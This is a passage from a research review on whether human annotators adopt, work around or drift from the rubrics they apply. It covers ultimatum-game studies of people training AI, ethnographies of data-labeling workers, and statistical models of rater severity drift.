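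Matching an expert's mental model on a test is evidence of learning, but people can learn a standard they don't share, just as an atheist can pass a theology exam. Assessors would show agreement if they still applied the standard when free to judge by their own. Gorman, Davis and DeRemer collected scores, tests of knowledge and the reasoning behind scores, but never asked for a free judgment after training.

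Ballard came somewhat closer by asking assessors what they thought was important. She trained 31 undergraduates with no scoring experience to use a rubric for essays by learners of English. It had five categories (content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics), each worth 20 points. One group saw the categories in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. At several points, the students rated the importance of the rubric's criteria from 1 to 10. They also wrote down as much of the rubric as they could remember. The table shows averages across the five categories.

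| | Before training | After training | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, first group | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Importance, second group | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Rubric recalled, first group | – | 58% | 35% |
| Rubric recalled, second group | – | 47% | 24% |

The students forgot a large part of the rubric in five weeks but still considered its criteria nearly as important as they had just after training. This is roughly what one would expect if they had adopted the standard and not just memorized its wording. The gap between the most and least important categories also narrowed in both groups and was still narrower five weeks later, which would make sense if the students had adopted the rubric's equal weights.

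The results have several more ordinary explanations. Ballard didn't test whether the rise after training was larger than chance would produce, and without an untrained group she couldn't tell whether scoring any essays, or just retaking the survey, would have had the same effect. When all the ratings move towards the top of a scale, the gaps between them tend to shrink anyway. The students may also have remembered calling the criteria important before. Above all, they rated how important each criterion was when scoring an essay, so a student could answer correctly from her training while caring about something else in her own reading.

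The survey also covered only criteria from the rubric, so it could not have shown whether the students had come to care less about a quality the rubric left out, such as originality.

Ballard concludes that the order of the categories influenced how important the students thought each category was. If so, people can pick up accidental features of a rubric as well as its content. The evidence is weak, though. After five weeks, the group that had seen mechanics first rated it at 7.7 and the group that had seen it last rated it at 6.9, but they had already rated it at 7.5 and 6.5 before either group saw a rubric. The groups' patterns of ratings across the categories showed no statistically significant difference.

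A simple addition to the research on managers would provide better evidence. Some weeks after the training, someone with no connection to the course could ask the trained students and the control group which of two managers they would rather work for. One manager might challenge people's ideas openly, while the other avoids conflict but is funny and easy to talk to. As with answers A and B, the experts would have to score one manager higher while most untrained students preferred the other. If the trained students chose the manager the experts scored higher more often than the control group did, they would be applying the standard without being asked to.

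## Do the effects of a judging task outlast the task?

Studies of trained assessors usually end while the assessors still have a reason to apply the standard they learned. Some psychologists have instead given people a judging task, removed whatever was influencing their judgments, and observed how they judged without it. In several of these experiments, people kept judging much as they had before, in one case days later.

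Participants divided small sums of money or classified patches of colored cells, and none of the tasks used a rubric for quality. The experiments are therefore better evidence that judging tasks can have carry-over effects than that rubrics cause them.

### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

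*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments using this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's own summary, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and told the others nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though this cost them money.

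In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. In every round, the training group saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI." They accepted fewer of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, and the reported statistics imply an effect size of about d = 0.36.

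These participants expected to play against the AI later, so they may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves. In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves (d of about 0.69 and 0.62 relative to the control group). The pattern also held when nobody in the study would meet the AI, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work. Participants again gave up money to make the AI fairer in another version, which left out the webcam picture so that they would feel less observed.

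Participants who rejected offers gave up little money. The researchers drew one of the 24 rounds at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, or an average loss of just over half a cent. An annotator who departs from her instructions risks more, because she could lose her job.

The 2024 experiments also had a follow-up session, in which the researchers told participants that their choices would no longer train AI. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* says this session took place two or three days after the first. Those who had trained the AI still played as they had in the first session, which had lasted only about five minutes. Kool, one of the researchers, described "clear patterns of persistence of behavior."

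### Was it a habit?

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new way of responding had become habitual. If five minutes can create a habit that lasts for days, months of annotation could plausibly create stronger ones. But the participants came back to the same game with the same kind of offers, and some may simply have repeated what they remembered doing. Others may have resented a low offer from an AI they thought they had taught to be fair. A follow-up with a different game would have shown whether the change went beyond this task.

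The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out."

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) explored this possibility in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, using three experiments in which the AI learned to respond to proposals instead of making them. This reverses the incentive. A participant who accepts every stingy offer earns more now and also teaches the AI to accept such offers, which will earn more money for whoever makes proposals to it in the follow-up session. Participants who trained the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman, Ho and Kool take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. The result is evidence against a calculated plan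 to earn more, but a participant could also have deliberated and decided that fairness was worth the money.

Knowing that their data will train an AI may not be enough to change people's behavior. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read about how the training worked. Most agreed to the training, and most chose not to read about it. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. In a second experiment, a brief explanation changed behavior about as much as a detailed one.

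Like the players in these experiments, annotators know that their judgments will train an AI, and they usually have to read about the purpose of the task. But the players were given no standard and acted more strictly on their own idea of fairness, whereas a rubric asks annotators to apply someone else's idea of quality. Knowing that an AI is learning from them might therefore make annotators more demanding by their own standards. This effect should be equal for people who rate with and without a rubric, so comparing the two groups would cancel it out.

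### Errors that outlasted an adviser

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) exposed participants to an outside influence and then removed it. Participants judged whether images of tissue, made up of dark and light cells, showed signs of an invented disease. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Everyone practiced until they got at least five out of six samples right.

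In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples. About half of them saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, above each image. It was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten. In those ten, 40% of the cells were the color that indicated disease and 60% were the other color, so they were negative by the rule, but the recommendation was positive. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without recommendations.

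In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the adviser, some starting with it and others without it. The table shows how often they misclassified the samples on which the adviser was wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, adviser then none | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, no adviser at all | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, adviser then none | 37% | 33% |
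| Experiment 3, none then adviser | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, participants' error rate fell by about half without the adviser, but it was still more than three times as high as in the group that had never had an adviser. In the third experiment, the drop was not statistically significant. Participants made almost no errors on the other samples, so the task itself wasn't confusing them.

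The researchers also included five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule couldn't settle them. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the adviser called 58% of these samples positive, compared with 43% for those who had not (d = 0.37). In the third, the figures were 74% and 53% (d = 0.61).

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the adviser may have needed time to start examining the images carefully again, or they may have learned its mistake. People's guesses on the evenly split samples favor the second explanation, because they still leaned the adviser's way even though nobody could find the right answer by looking more carefully. People may have concluded that a sample needed only 40% of its cells in the relevant color to count as positive, which would explain both their errors on the old samples and their guesses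 on the new ones.

Such a conclusion is a belief about how to recognize a disease, and a person can adopt it without changing what they value. People can also keep it despite some doubt about its source. In the second experiment, 58% of the people with an adviser reported noticing errors in its advice, and in the third, 80.7% of all participants did.

Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term," but their participants started the second phase straight after the first. The experiments show that the influence outlasted the advice by a few dozen images, but not whether it would have lasted until the next day.

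This task most resembles the work of annotators who learn from examples with a known answer, or who see a model's suggested score before giving their own. If the examples share a mistake, annotators might keep making it after the examples are gone, and might extend it to answers the examples didn't cover. But the tissue samples, apart from the evenly split ones, had a correct classification, while a chatbot's answer often has no correct score. Someone who misjudges a sample can find the error by counting the cells, but an annotator has no similar way to check whether she now gives completeness too much weight.

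The third experiment also bears on whether having an earlier standard protects people from later influence. Sauder suspected that deans who had worked before the law school rankings existed would question the rankings more. Vicente and Matute similarly expected people who had first done the task alone to resist the adviser, but these participants' error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the adviser was introduced. This is only weak evidence against Sauder's idea, because the participants had learned their standard a few minutes earlier and had no attachment to it.

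### A choice can reveal a preference without changing it

Annotators who compare answers make hundreds of choices, and choosing may affect what they like. In the classic experiments, people rate some items, choose between two they rated about the same, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall, as if people had convinced themselves that they had chosen well.

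The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen objected that the same result would appear even if choosing changed nothing, because ratings contain random error. Suppose an annotator likes answer A at 7 out of 10 and answer B at 5, but on the day of the first rating she happens to give both a 6. She will probably choose A, because she does prefer it. When she rates the answers again, she will on average give them about 7 and 5. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers will have grown from 0 to about 2 points, although her preferences have stayed the same.

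A fair test needs a second group that rates the items twice before choosing. If the gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected items grows by 2 points in both groups, choosing had no effect. If it grows by 2 points in this group and by 3 in the group that chose before the second rating, choosing accounts for about 1 point.

Researchers who study annotators could make the same mistake if they selected pairs that each annotator had first rated as equal, then measured how her ratings changed after she chose between them. They would find that her ratings moved towards her choices even if months of work had not changed her preferences. They can avoid this by selecting the pairs in advance, without using her ratings.

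Even if the effect of choosing is real, it might not apply to scores given under a rubric. An annotator who picks response A because the weights add up that way has less need to justify the choice to herself than one who picks it freely. If she thinks the result is wrong, she can blame the rubric, as the Korean teacher Susan did with her students' grades.

### Adopting another person's idea of fairness

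An experiment on fairness is much closer to annotators' situation. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) had people judge for themselves, then apply someone else's standard with feedback, and finally judge for themselves again.

The 200 participants first played the ultimatum game as the player who accepts or rejects offers. Some offers gave them less than half the money and others more than half, up to 90 cents out of a dollar. Most people reject offers that are unfair to them but happily accept offers that are unfair to the other player. Participants also rated the fairness of most offers from 1 to 7.

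Next, they made 100 decisions on behalf of another player, called the Teacher, with none of their own money at stake. After each decision, they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. Half the participants had a Teacher who objected only to getting too little. The other half had a Teacher who also tended to reject offers that gave the Teacher too much, and rated them as unfair. Finally, participants went back to playing for themselves, without feedback.

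In a second experiment, participants got no feedback on the most extreme offers, so they had to work out what the Teacher would think of those offers. The table shows how much more participants with the stricter Teacher changed from the first stage to the last than those with the other Teacher.

| Offer to the participant | Feedback on this offer? | Extra rejections | Extra change in fairness rating |
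|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents of a dollar | Yes | +10 points | −0.86 |
| 90 cents of a dollar | Yes | +15 points | −1.04 |
| 90 cents of a dollar (second experiment) | No | +12 points | −0.97 |

Each rejection figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point effect runs from about 7 to 23. Most people's choices can't have changed completely, but many became more willing to turn down money because they were getting too much of it.

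The last row suggests that participants had learned something more general than a list of correct responses. Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how people learned during the middle stage. Simple reinforcement learning stores a separate value for accepting or rejecting each type of offer, so feedback on a 70-cent offer teaches nothing about a 90-cent one. The model that fitted best assumes that people try to infer how much the Teacher minds inequality. It builds on a formula by the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

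value of accepting = own share − envy × (amount by which the other gets more) − guilt × (amount by which the other gets less)

Rejecting is worth 0. Accepting 70 cents when the other player gets 30 is worth 70 − guilt × 40, which is negative if guilt is above 1.75. Accepting 90 cents when the other player gets 10 is worth 90 − guilt × 80, which is negative if guilt is above about 1.13. Random variation aside, a Teacher who rejects the 70-cent offer must therefore also reject the 90-cent offer. Someone who has inferred the Teacher's guilt can work this out without seeing the Teacher's response.

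The model describes how people predicted the Teacher, which they could have done without agreeing with the Teacher. Better evidence of agreement is that they later chose to give up more of their own money in the game, without feedback on whether they had matched the Teacher. The people who learned a rule in the driving game were never tested this way.

There are still reasons to doubt that their values changed. Participants played for themselves right after playing for the Teacher, so the Teacher's responses were fresh in their minds, and they may have guessed what the study was about. The fairness ratings are especially vulnerable to these influences because participants had just seen the Teacher use the same seven-point scale. The main results still held when the researchers excluded participants who doubted the Teacher was real.

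The comparison also lacks a neutral group. Part of the difference may have arisen because participants whose Teacher accepted 90 cents without complaint became more comfortable with taking the larger share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. However, they had found little spontaneous change in an earlier study of offers that shortchange the participant, where the comparison group had a Teacher with random preferences.

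The middle stage of the fairness experiment is the most like annotation, since it resembles the practice tasks for Sparrow's raters. But participants inferred a standard from one person's reactions, while a rubric states its criteria. A person's reactions may be more persuasive than a list, because people can sympathize with someone who feels bad about taking too much. However, the Teacher had only about a hundred decisions to influence participants, and an annotator may apply a rubric thousands of times. Repeating the experiment with chatbot answers, a written rubric and a final stage some weeks later would come close to a direct test.

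Annotators also learn from one another's judgments when a vendor checks their agreement. In an experiment from *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (2025), some participants gave their own judgments, guessed those of earlier participants, and then judged again. Most who encountered strict judgments became stricter, but most who encountered lenient ones did not become more lenient. Among those who encountered strict judgments, the participants who had started out more lenient also later acted more for others' benefit.

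Annotators who want to keep their agreement rate up do something close to guessing what others think, and the experiment suggests that such guessing can affect people's own judgments, at least for a short time. If the difference between strict and lenient standards also holds for annotation, a team that penalizes every small error might influence its members more than a team that overlooks small errors. An annotator who joined the strict team could then start to mind the small error in answer B, even when choosing an answer only for herself.

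## Do annotators adopt, work around or rewrite the rubric?

Workers at annotation companies apply other people's standards all day, while people in laboratory experiments use a new standard for only minutes or hours. Several research teams have observed these workers and asked what they think of their instructions. Most of the workers label images or social media posts rather than rate chatbots, but their instructions, like a rubric, set out in advance what counts as a correct judgment.

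### Labels that seemed obvious

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighborhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, paid by the picture and had a pool of about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

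At both companies, the client supplied the categories, a manager explained them to the team, and reviewers and quality analysts checked the results. Annotators who were unsure of a label usually asked the person above them rather than each other, and the question could go up the hierarchy until it reached the client. For a project on damaged cars, annotators in Sofia whose labels differed had to come into the office for "alignment meetings." Eva, the company's founder, described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding."

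In another project in Sofia, annotators labeled every face in a collection of phone pictures by sex, age group and one of seven ethnicities. The researchers thought this would be difficult, but Ali, who managed the project, was surprised that they asked about it. He zoomed in on a woman's face to show how he could judge her age and told them, "Everything is clear!" None of the annotators had come to him with a question.

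Miceli and colleagues call this naturalization, a term from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. It means that people come to accept a classification as the way things are, even though someone with power chose it to suit their own interests. The annotators mostly saw the labels as self-evident. They also assumed that clients and managers knew better which label was right.

Miceli and colleagues report that the clients' labels mostly matched the annotators' own perceptions. Annotators who find a label self-evident aren't merely obeying, but they may have sorted faces in much the same way before they took the job. The researchers had no record of what the annotators thought beforehand.

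Trusting the client's authority doesn't require a change of values either. A company building an app for insurers can decide what counts as severe damage for that app, and an annotator can accept its definition much as a player accepts the rules of a game. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, was sure of her interpretation until a client corrected it. She concluded, "I had been wrong all along." She could have meant that she had misjudged the images or what the client wanted. Eva's answer combined obedience and belief. When in doubt, she said, "we usually obey everything that they say," because the client's interpretation usually makes sense.

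In one project, a potential client sent the team in Buenos Aires footage of a gas station without any categories and left them to decide how to classify the vehicles. The annotators debated whether an SUV was a car, and several worried about not knowing what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, a quality analyst. The company was competing for a contract, which constrained the team's judgments. Zhu and Rzeszotarski describe the same situation, in which annotators have no rubric but still have to guess someone's intentions.

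The interviews in Sofia are also hard to interpret because many of the annotators spoke limited English and gave simplified answers. Colleagues sometimes translated for them, and the founder had helped select them. An annotator interviewed under these conditions might well call the work easy regardless of what she thought of the categories.

### Following instructions under threat of a ban

For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, mostly with workers at the Buenos Aires company and on three online platforms in Venezuela. Some of the interviews also appear in the 2020 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

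The platform workers had strong reasons to obey. They earned about $20 a week on average and put the local minimum wage at about $1 a month. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost the money. Olivia, who has diabetes and buys her own insulin, had no other income.

Instructions for one rating job included both "We value your individual opinion" and "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." In practice, quality meant agreement with whoever ordered the data. "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines," an engineer at a client company said. The platforms checked workers automatically by showing them the same item twice and comparing their answers with existing labels. They apparently also compared workers with one another and treated the most common answer as correct.

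Some workers followed instructions they disagreed with, which is compliance in Kelman's sense. Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts, said the clients would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. If he used his own reading, they would mark his work wrong. Like the Korean teachers who disliked their rubric, he knew both standards and could explain where they differed.

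Cecilia's case is less clear. Her platform put new workers through an unpaid "boot camp," where trainers told her "you have to think like a machine and not like a human." Taken literally, this means setting aside one's own judgment rather than changing it. But the trainers also gave a reason, which she repeated to the researchers. If she labeled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might learn to treat it as one and cause a terrible accident. She presumably already wanted to prevent accidents, so by Kelman's account she could have internalized the rule.

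Workers also found ways around the system. In Facebook and WhatsApp groups, they warned one another about faulty tasks that marked correct answers as mistakes. Some wrote Spanish guides to instructions that were available only in English or in poor translations. The guides explained the categories with examples and gave advice on keeping accuracy scores high and avoiding a ban.

A worker can use such a guide to produce the expected answers without agreeing with the instructions, or even reading them closely. Developers would see only accurate labels. If the work did shift the worker's values, it might shift them towards other workers' interpretation of the instructions rather than the client's.

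### Personal standards in the labels

Even detailed instructions leave some decisions to the annotator. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) draws on interviews with freelancers and company employees and observation of their work. It reports that workers' social positions influenced how they collected and labeled images involving identity, such as a person's demographic group or clothing. Social biases entered the data when clients' instructions didn't address these differences in perspective.

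Rifat, Safir and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making*, found that annotators used personal reasoning even when they had a fixed scale. They held a three-hour discussion with six people in Bangladesh who had scored YouTube comments about religious conflict for violence, from 0 (peaceful) to 4 (killing or attacking). One annotator, a Muslim woman, gave a 3 to a comment saying that female journalists should wear the hijab. She explained, "It is my right what dress I would wear or not."

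She had taken a comment about a stranger personally, but she may still have followed the scale. Level 3 included "re-socialization," which could arguably cover pressure on women to dress differently, so she could have given the score the rubric required even though her reason was personal.

The annotators said they had tried to keep their biases out and be objective, but they were not unanimous on more than 1,200 of the 6,046 comments. Muslim annotators also gave some comments that were offensive to Hindus higher violence scores than Hindu annotators did. Rifat and colleagues suggest the Muslim annotators may have been overcompensating. If so, their scores reflected an effort to be fair, or to seem fair, to another group, rather than the scale alone or their first reactions.

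Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure annotators' discretion, meaning their freedom to decide which answer is better. They used 21 principles for chatbots, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. For pairs of answers from two public datasets, they had the language model GPT-4o decide which answer, if either, each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favored an answer favored the same one, or no principle favored either answer.

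When the principles agreed, annotators chose against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of cases for overall preferences in the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotators had never seen the 21 principles, so they can't have been rejecting them as a rubric. Some of the mismatches may also be GPT-4o's mistakes.

The method could still be useful for studying changes in annotators. When two principles conflict, an annotator's choice sides with one of them. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a priority, *w*, that best predicts these choices:

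P(annotator sides with principle 1 over principle 2) = σ(w₁ − w₂)

σ turns a difference into a probability, as in the formula for training reward models. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories and cruelty ranked near the top, while being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom.

Researchers might be able to detect application capture by estimating an annotator's priorities from their free judgments before and after months of rubric work. The wording and format of the question would have to stay the same. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the priorities behind people's judgments of which answer was safer differed from those behind their overall preferences, with about 32% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order.

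### Changing the criteria while grading

People who write their own criteria often change them once they start grading. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They observed nine people who had built products on language models. The participants used a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks, then graded outputs as good or bad to see whether the checks matched their judgment. In the standard task, a model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets.

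Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the plain name "Nike" and was no longer sure what a rule about hashtags should forbid, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

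The participants may have been discovering what they already wanted. Someone who wants a useful list might realize that "all proper nouns" described it too strictly. Nguyen would not call this value capture, because the participants changed the measure when it stopped serving their purpose. But changing "all" to "most" also brought the standard closer to what the model usually produced. If reading outputs can lower people's standards, annotators' values could change over months of work even without a rubric.

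One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Nobody had imposed the criteria or threatened this person's pay. People can evidently follow a standard they set themselves even when they no longer fully accept it.

Most paid annotators can't edit their rubric. If their criteria drift in the same way, they will disagree with the rubric more as they gain experience. This is the opposite of internalization, though it might not show in their scores. Shankar and colleagues doubt that a longer session would have settled the participants' criteria, since these depended on the outputs they were judging. But the participants were volunteers who used the tool for at most 40 minutes. Annotators who spend months on similar answers may see few surprises after the first weeks.

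### Asking annotators to examine their judgments

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers reflect on how their backgrounds affected their judgments, a practice the researchers call reflexive annotating. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for luxury skincare. Finally, they reread the advertisements, marked passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained how their identity had influenced their view. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five workers later gave hour-long interviews.

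One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair" but, on reflection, objected that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Other workers recognized limits to their perspective, such as having no experience of disability. Some wrote very little, and one man's explanation was the single word "Women." Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision not to invest more effort or emotion, but the man may have been in a hurry.

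Only a few cases suggest that anyone's view changed, and no comparison group reread the texts without the questions about identity. The researchers had also chosen texts with obvious cues about fairness. The woman may always have thought it unfair to exclude fluent speakers and missed that line at first. In that case, reflection changed what she noticed rather than her values. Even so, if a rubric has made annotators overlook a remark like the one about the link in answer B, occasionally asking them what the criteria leave out might bring it back to their attention.

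### How working conditions affect the response

The contrast between Buenos Aires and the Venezuelan platforms somewhat supports Kelman's idea that people internalize a standard when they trust its source and merely comply when someone controls them. Employees in Buenos Aires had a regular salary and colleagues to consult. "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated," said Nati, who had lost her previous job. Most workers there said they would defer to the client when unsure, because the client knew what the product needed. Platform workers, who faced bans and could not send feedback to clients, voiced the sharpest disagreements that Miceli and Posada quote.

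But the two groups differed in other ways. The researchers interviewed the employees in person, and found some of the platform workers through online groups where people exchange advice and warnings. Members of these groups may be more critical than other workers. Gonzalo was also judging insults to people like himself, so he had more to disagree with than someone counting vehicles at a gas station.

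The evidence for compliance and workarounds is fairly strong, because the researchers could examine the warnings, automatic checks and workers' guides directly instead of relying only on what people told them. Annotators seem to revise a rubric only if they are free to change the criteria and see outputs varied enough to expose the criteria's faults. Shankar and colleagues saw people revise criteria as they graded, but only in a small group whose members were free to do so.

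Interviews provide much weaker evidence of adoption, because an annotator who has completely adopted a client's standard may no longer remember that it came from the client. She would call the labels obvious, as would someone who had agreed with the standard from the start. Trust in the client and good explanations may encourage adoption.

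## What do repeated ratings show about drift?

Repeated ratings let researchers look for rater drift by comparing, for example, an annotator's scores in March with her scores in September. Unlike interviews, this method doesn't rely on annotators to notice how they have changed.

Repeated ratings can show drift, but its cause is harder to identify. If an annotator's average score for chatbot answers falls from 3.9 to 3.4 out of 5 in six months, she may have become stricter or started to care more about something chatbots do badly. Or her employer may have tightened the guidelines, the answers may have become worse, or she may be tired.

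When an annotator's scores fall, researchers can rule out worse answers as the cause by having her score some of the same answers again, which is called a test-retest check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported such a check. One researcher interviewed for the paper thought the checks especially important for subjective tasks because, as people label data, "your understanding of the construct will change."

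Repeats also take time and money. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that they leave more room for carelessness, distraction and the tendency to relax one's standards when tired. An annotator who scores an answer differently the second time may simply be reading less closely.

### Severity, weights and consistency

An annotator's ratings can change in three ways that matter here. She can become more or less severe, give the criteria different weights, or become less consistent. Statisticians have the best tools for severity, because examination boards need to know whether a student got a low mark from a strict marker. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the marker together. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling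 for rater severity drift*, discusses versions in which severity varies over time. For two neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4, the model amounts to this:

log[ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = 1.7 × (θ_j − β_rt − d_k)

Here θ_j is the quality of student j's work, β_rt is the severity of marker r in period t, and d_k is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. The constant 1.7 makes the curve resemble a normal distribution. If an essay has a quality of 1 and d_4 is 0, a marker with a severity of 0 is about 5.5 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3. If her severity rises to 0.5, she is only about 2.3 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3.

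Some simpler models estimate one change in severity for the whole group, so they would miss drift if half the markers became stricter and half more lenient. Uto's model follows each marker and assumes that her severity in one period is probably close to her severity in the last:

β_rt ~ Normal(β_r,t−1, s_r)

The spread s_r is near zero for a steady marker and larger for one who drifts. This assumption makes the estimates more accurate when each marker scores only a few essays per period.

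The scores depend only on the difference between quality and severity. If all the markers became half a point stricter just as the essays became half a point better, the scores would stay the same. To detect these changes, researchers need some essays that markers score in both periods, or a good reason to think the essays are equally good in both. An examination board can often defend that assumption for a single round of marking, but an AI developer usually can't, because it is trying to improve the answers.

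Severity drops out when an annotator compares two answers, because she is equally strict with both. For comparisons, researchers can use a model of her priorities:

P(A over B) = σ( w_rt · (x_A − x_B) )

The list x_A gives answer A's score on each quality, x_B does the same for B, and w_rt gives annotator r's weights at time t. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. As before, σ turns the total into a probability. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits such a model to people's choices between chatbot answers, using about a dozen features, but it estimates one set of weights for everyone. To study drift, researchers would have to estimate separate weights for each person and date.

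The annotator in the emailing example originally weights her criteria so that answer A scores 1.5 points below B, which gives her an 18% chance of choosing A under the model. After capture, A scores 0.5 points above B, and the chance rises to 62%.

If she instead becomes less consistent, all her weights shrink by the same proportion. Halving her original weights would put A 0.75 points behind and raise her chance of choosing it from 18% to 32%, even though her relative priorities hadn't changed. Distinguishing this from a small change in priorities takes a varied set of pairs rather than a single one, because inconsistency, like guessing, never moves her chance of choosing a response past 50%.

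| What changes | In the model | What researchers would see on repeated items |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | β rises or falls | All scores move the same way, and the order of the answers stays the same |
| Priorities | Some weights grow relative to others | Choices reverse in a predictable direction when the answers have different strengths |
| Consistency | All weights shrink towards zero | Choices reverse in both directions, mostly between close answers |

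Only a change in the annotator's priorities could signal internalization. The weights she gives to different qualities in her free judgments would have to move towards the rubric's and stay there, while the weights of comparable people who worked without the rubric did not. Researchers would also have to score the answers on qualities missing from the rubric, such as insight, because otherwise they could not see those qualities lose weight.

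### Small drift in exam marking

Examination boards have applied the same rubrics to thousands of scripts for years, so their records should show whether long use changes how people score. *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) tracked markers' severity over three consecutive rounds of a test used in several states. Severity was fairly stable in mathematics. In English, markers became slightly stricter with short answers. With essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

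Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that the cumulative effect on students' results would have been less than one point on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points, or under a quarter of one percent of the scale.

Overall drift can be small even when individual markers change more. If some become stricter as others become more lenient, a student's expected result barely moves. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* covers markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency were not stable, so a marker's record in one round was a poor guide to the next.

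The essay results are the most relevant to values, because drift that differs by trait could mean that markers had started to care more about some traits than others. It could equally mean that they had changed their idea of what counts as a 3 for organization. These markers were also scoring by the rubric throughout, so their scores can't show whether they had adopted its values.

### Are people's priorities steadier than their scores?

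Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested severity and priorities separately. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from an AI system, and the seventh, based on a published paper in the researcher's field, appeared in both surveys without warning. Participants scored each idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and overall from 0 to 10.

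On average, the repeated idea's overall score rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence of drift, since the true average change could be zero. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is much stronger. The reliability of the overall score was 0.59, where 1 would mean everyone repeated their score exactly. The researchers estimate that one person's score for an idea would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that her opinion had changed.

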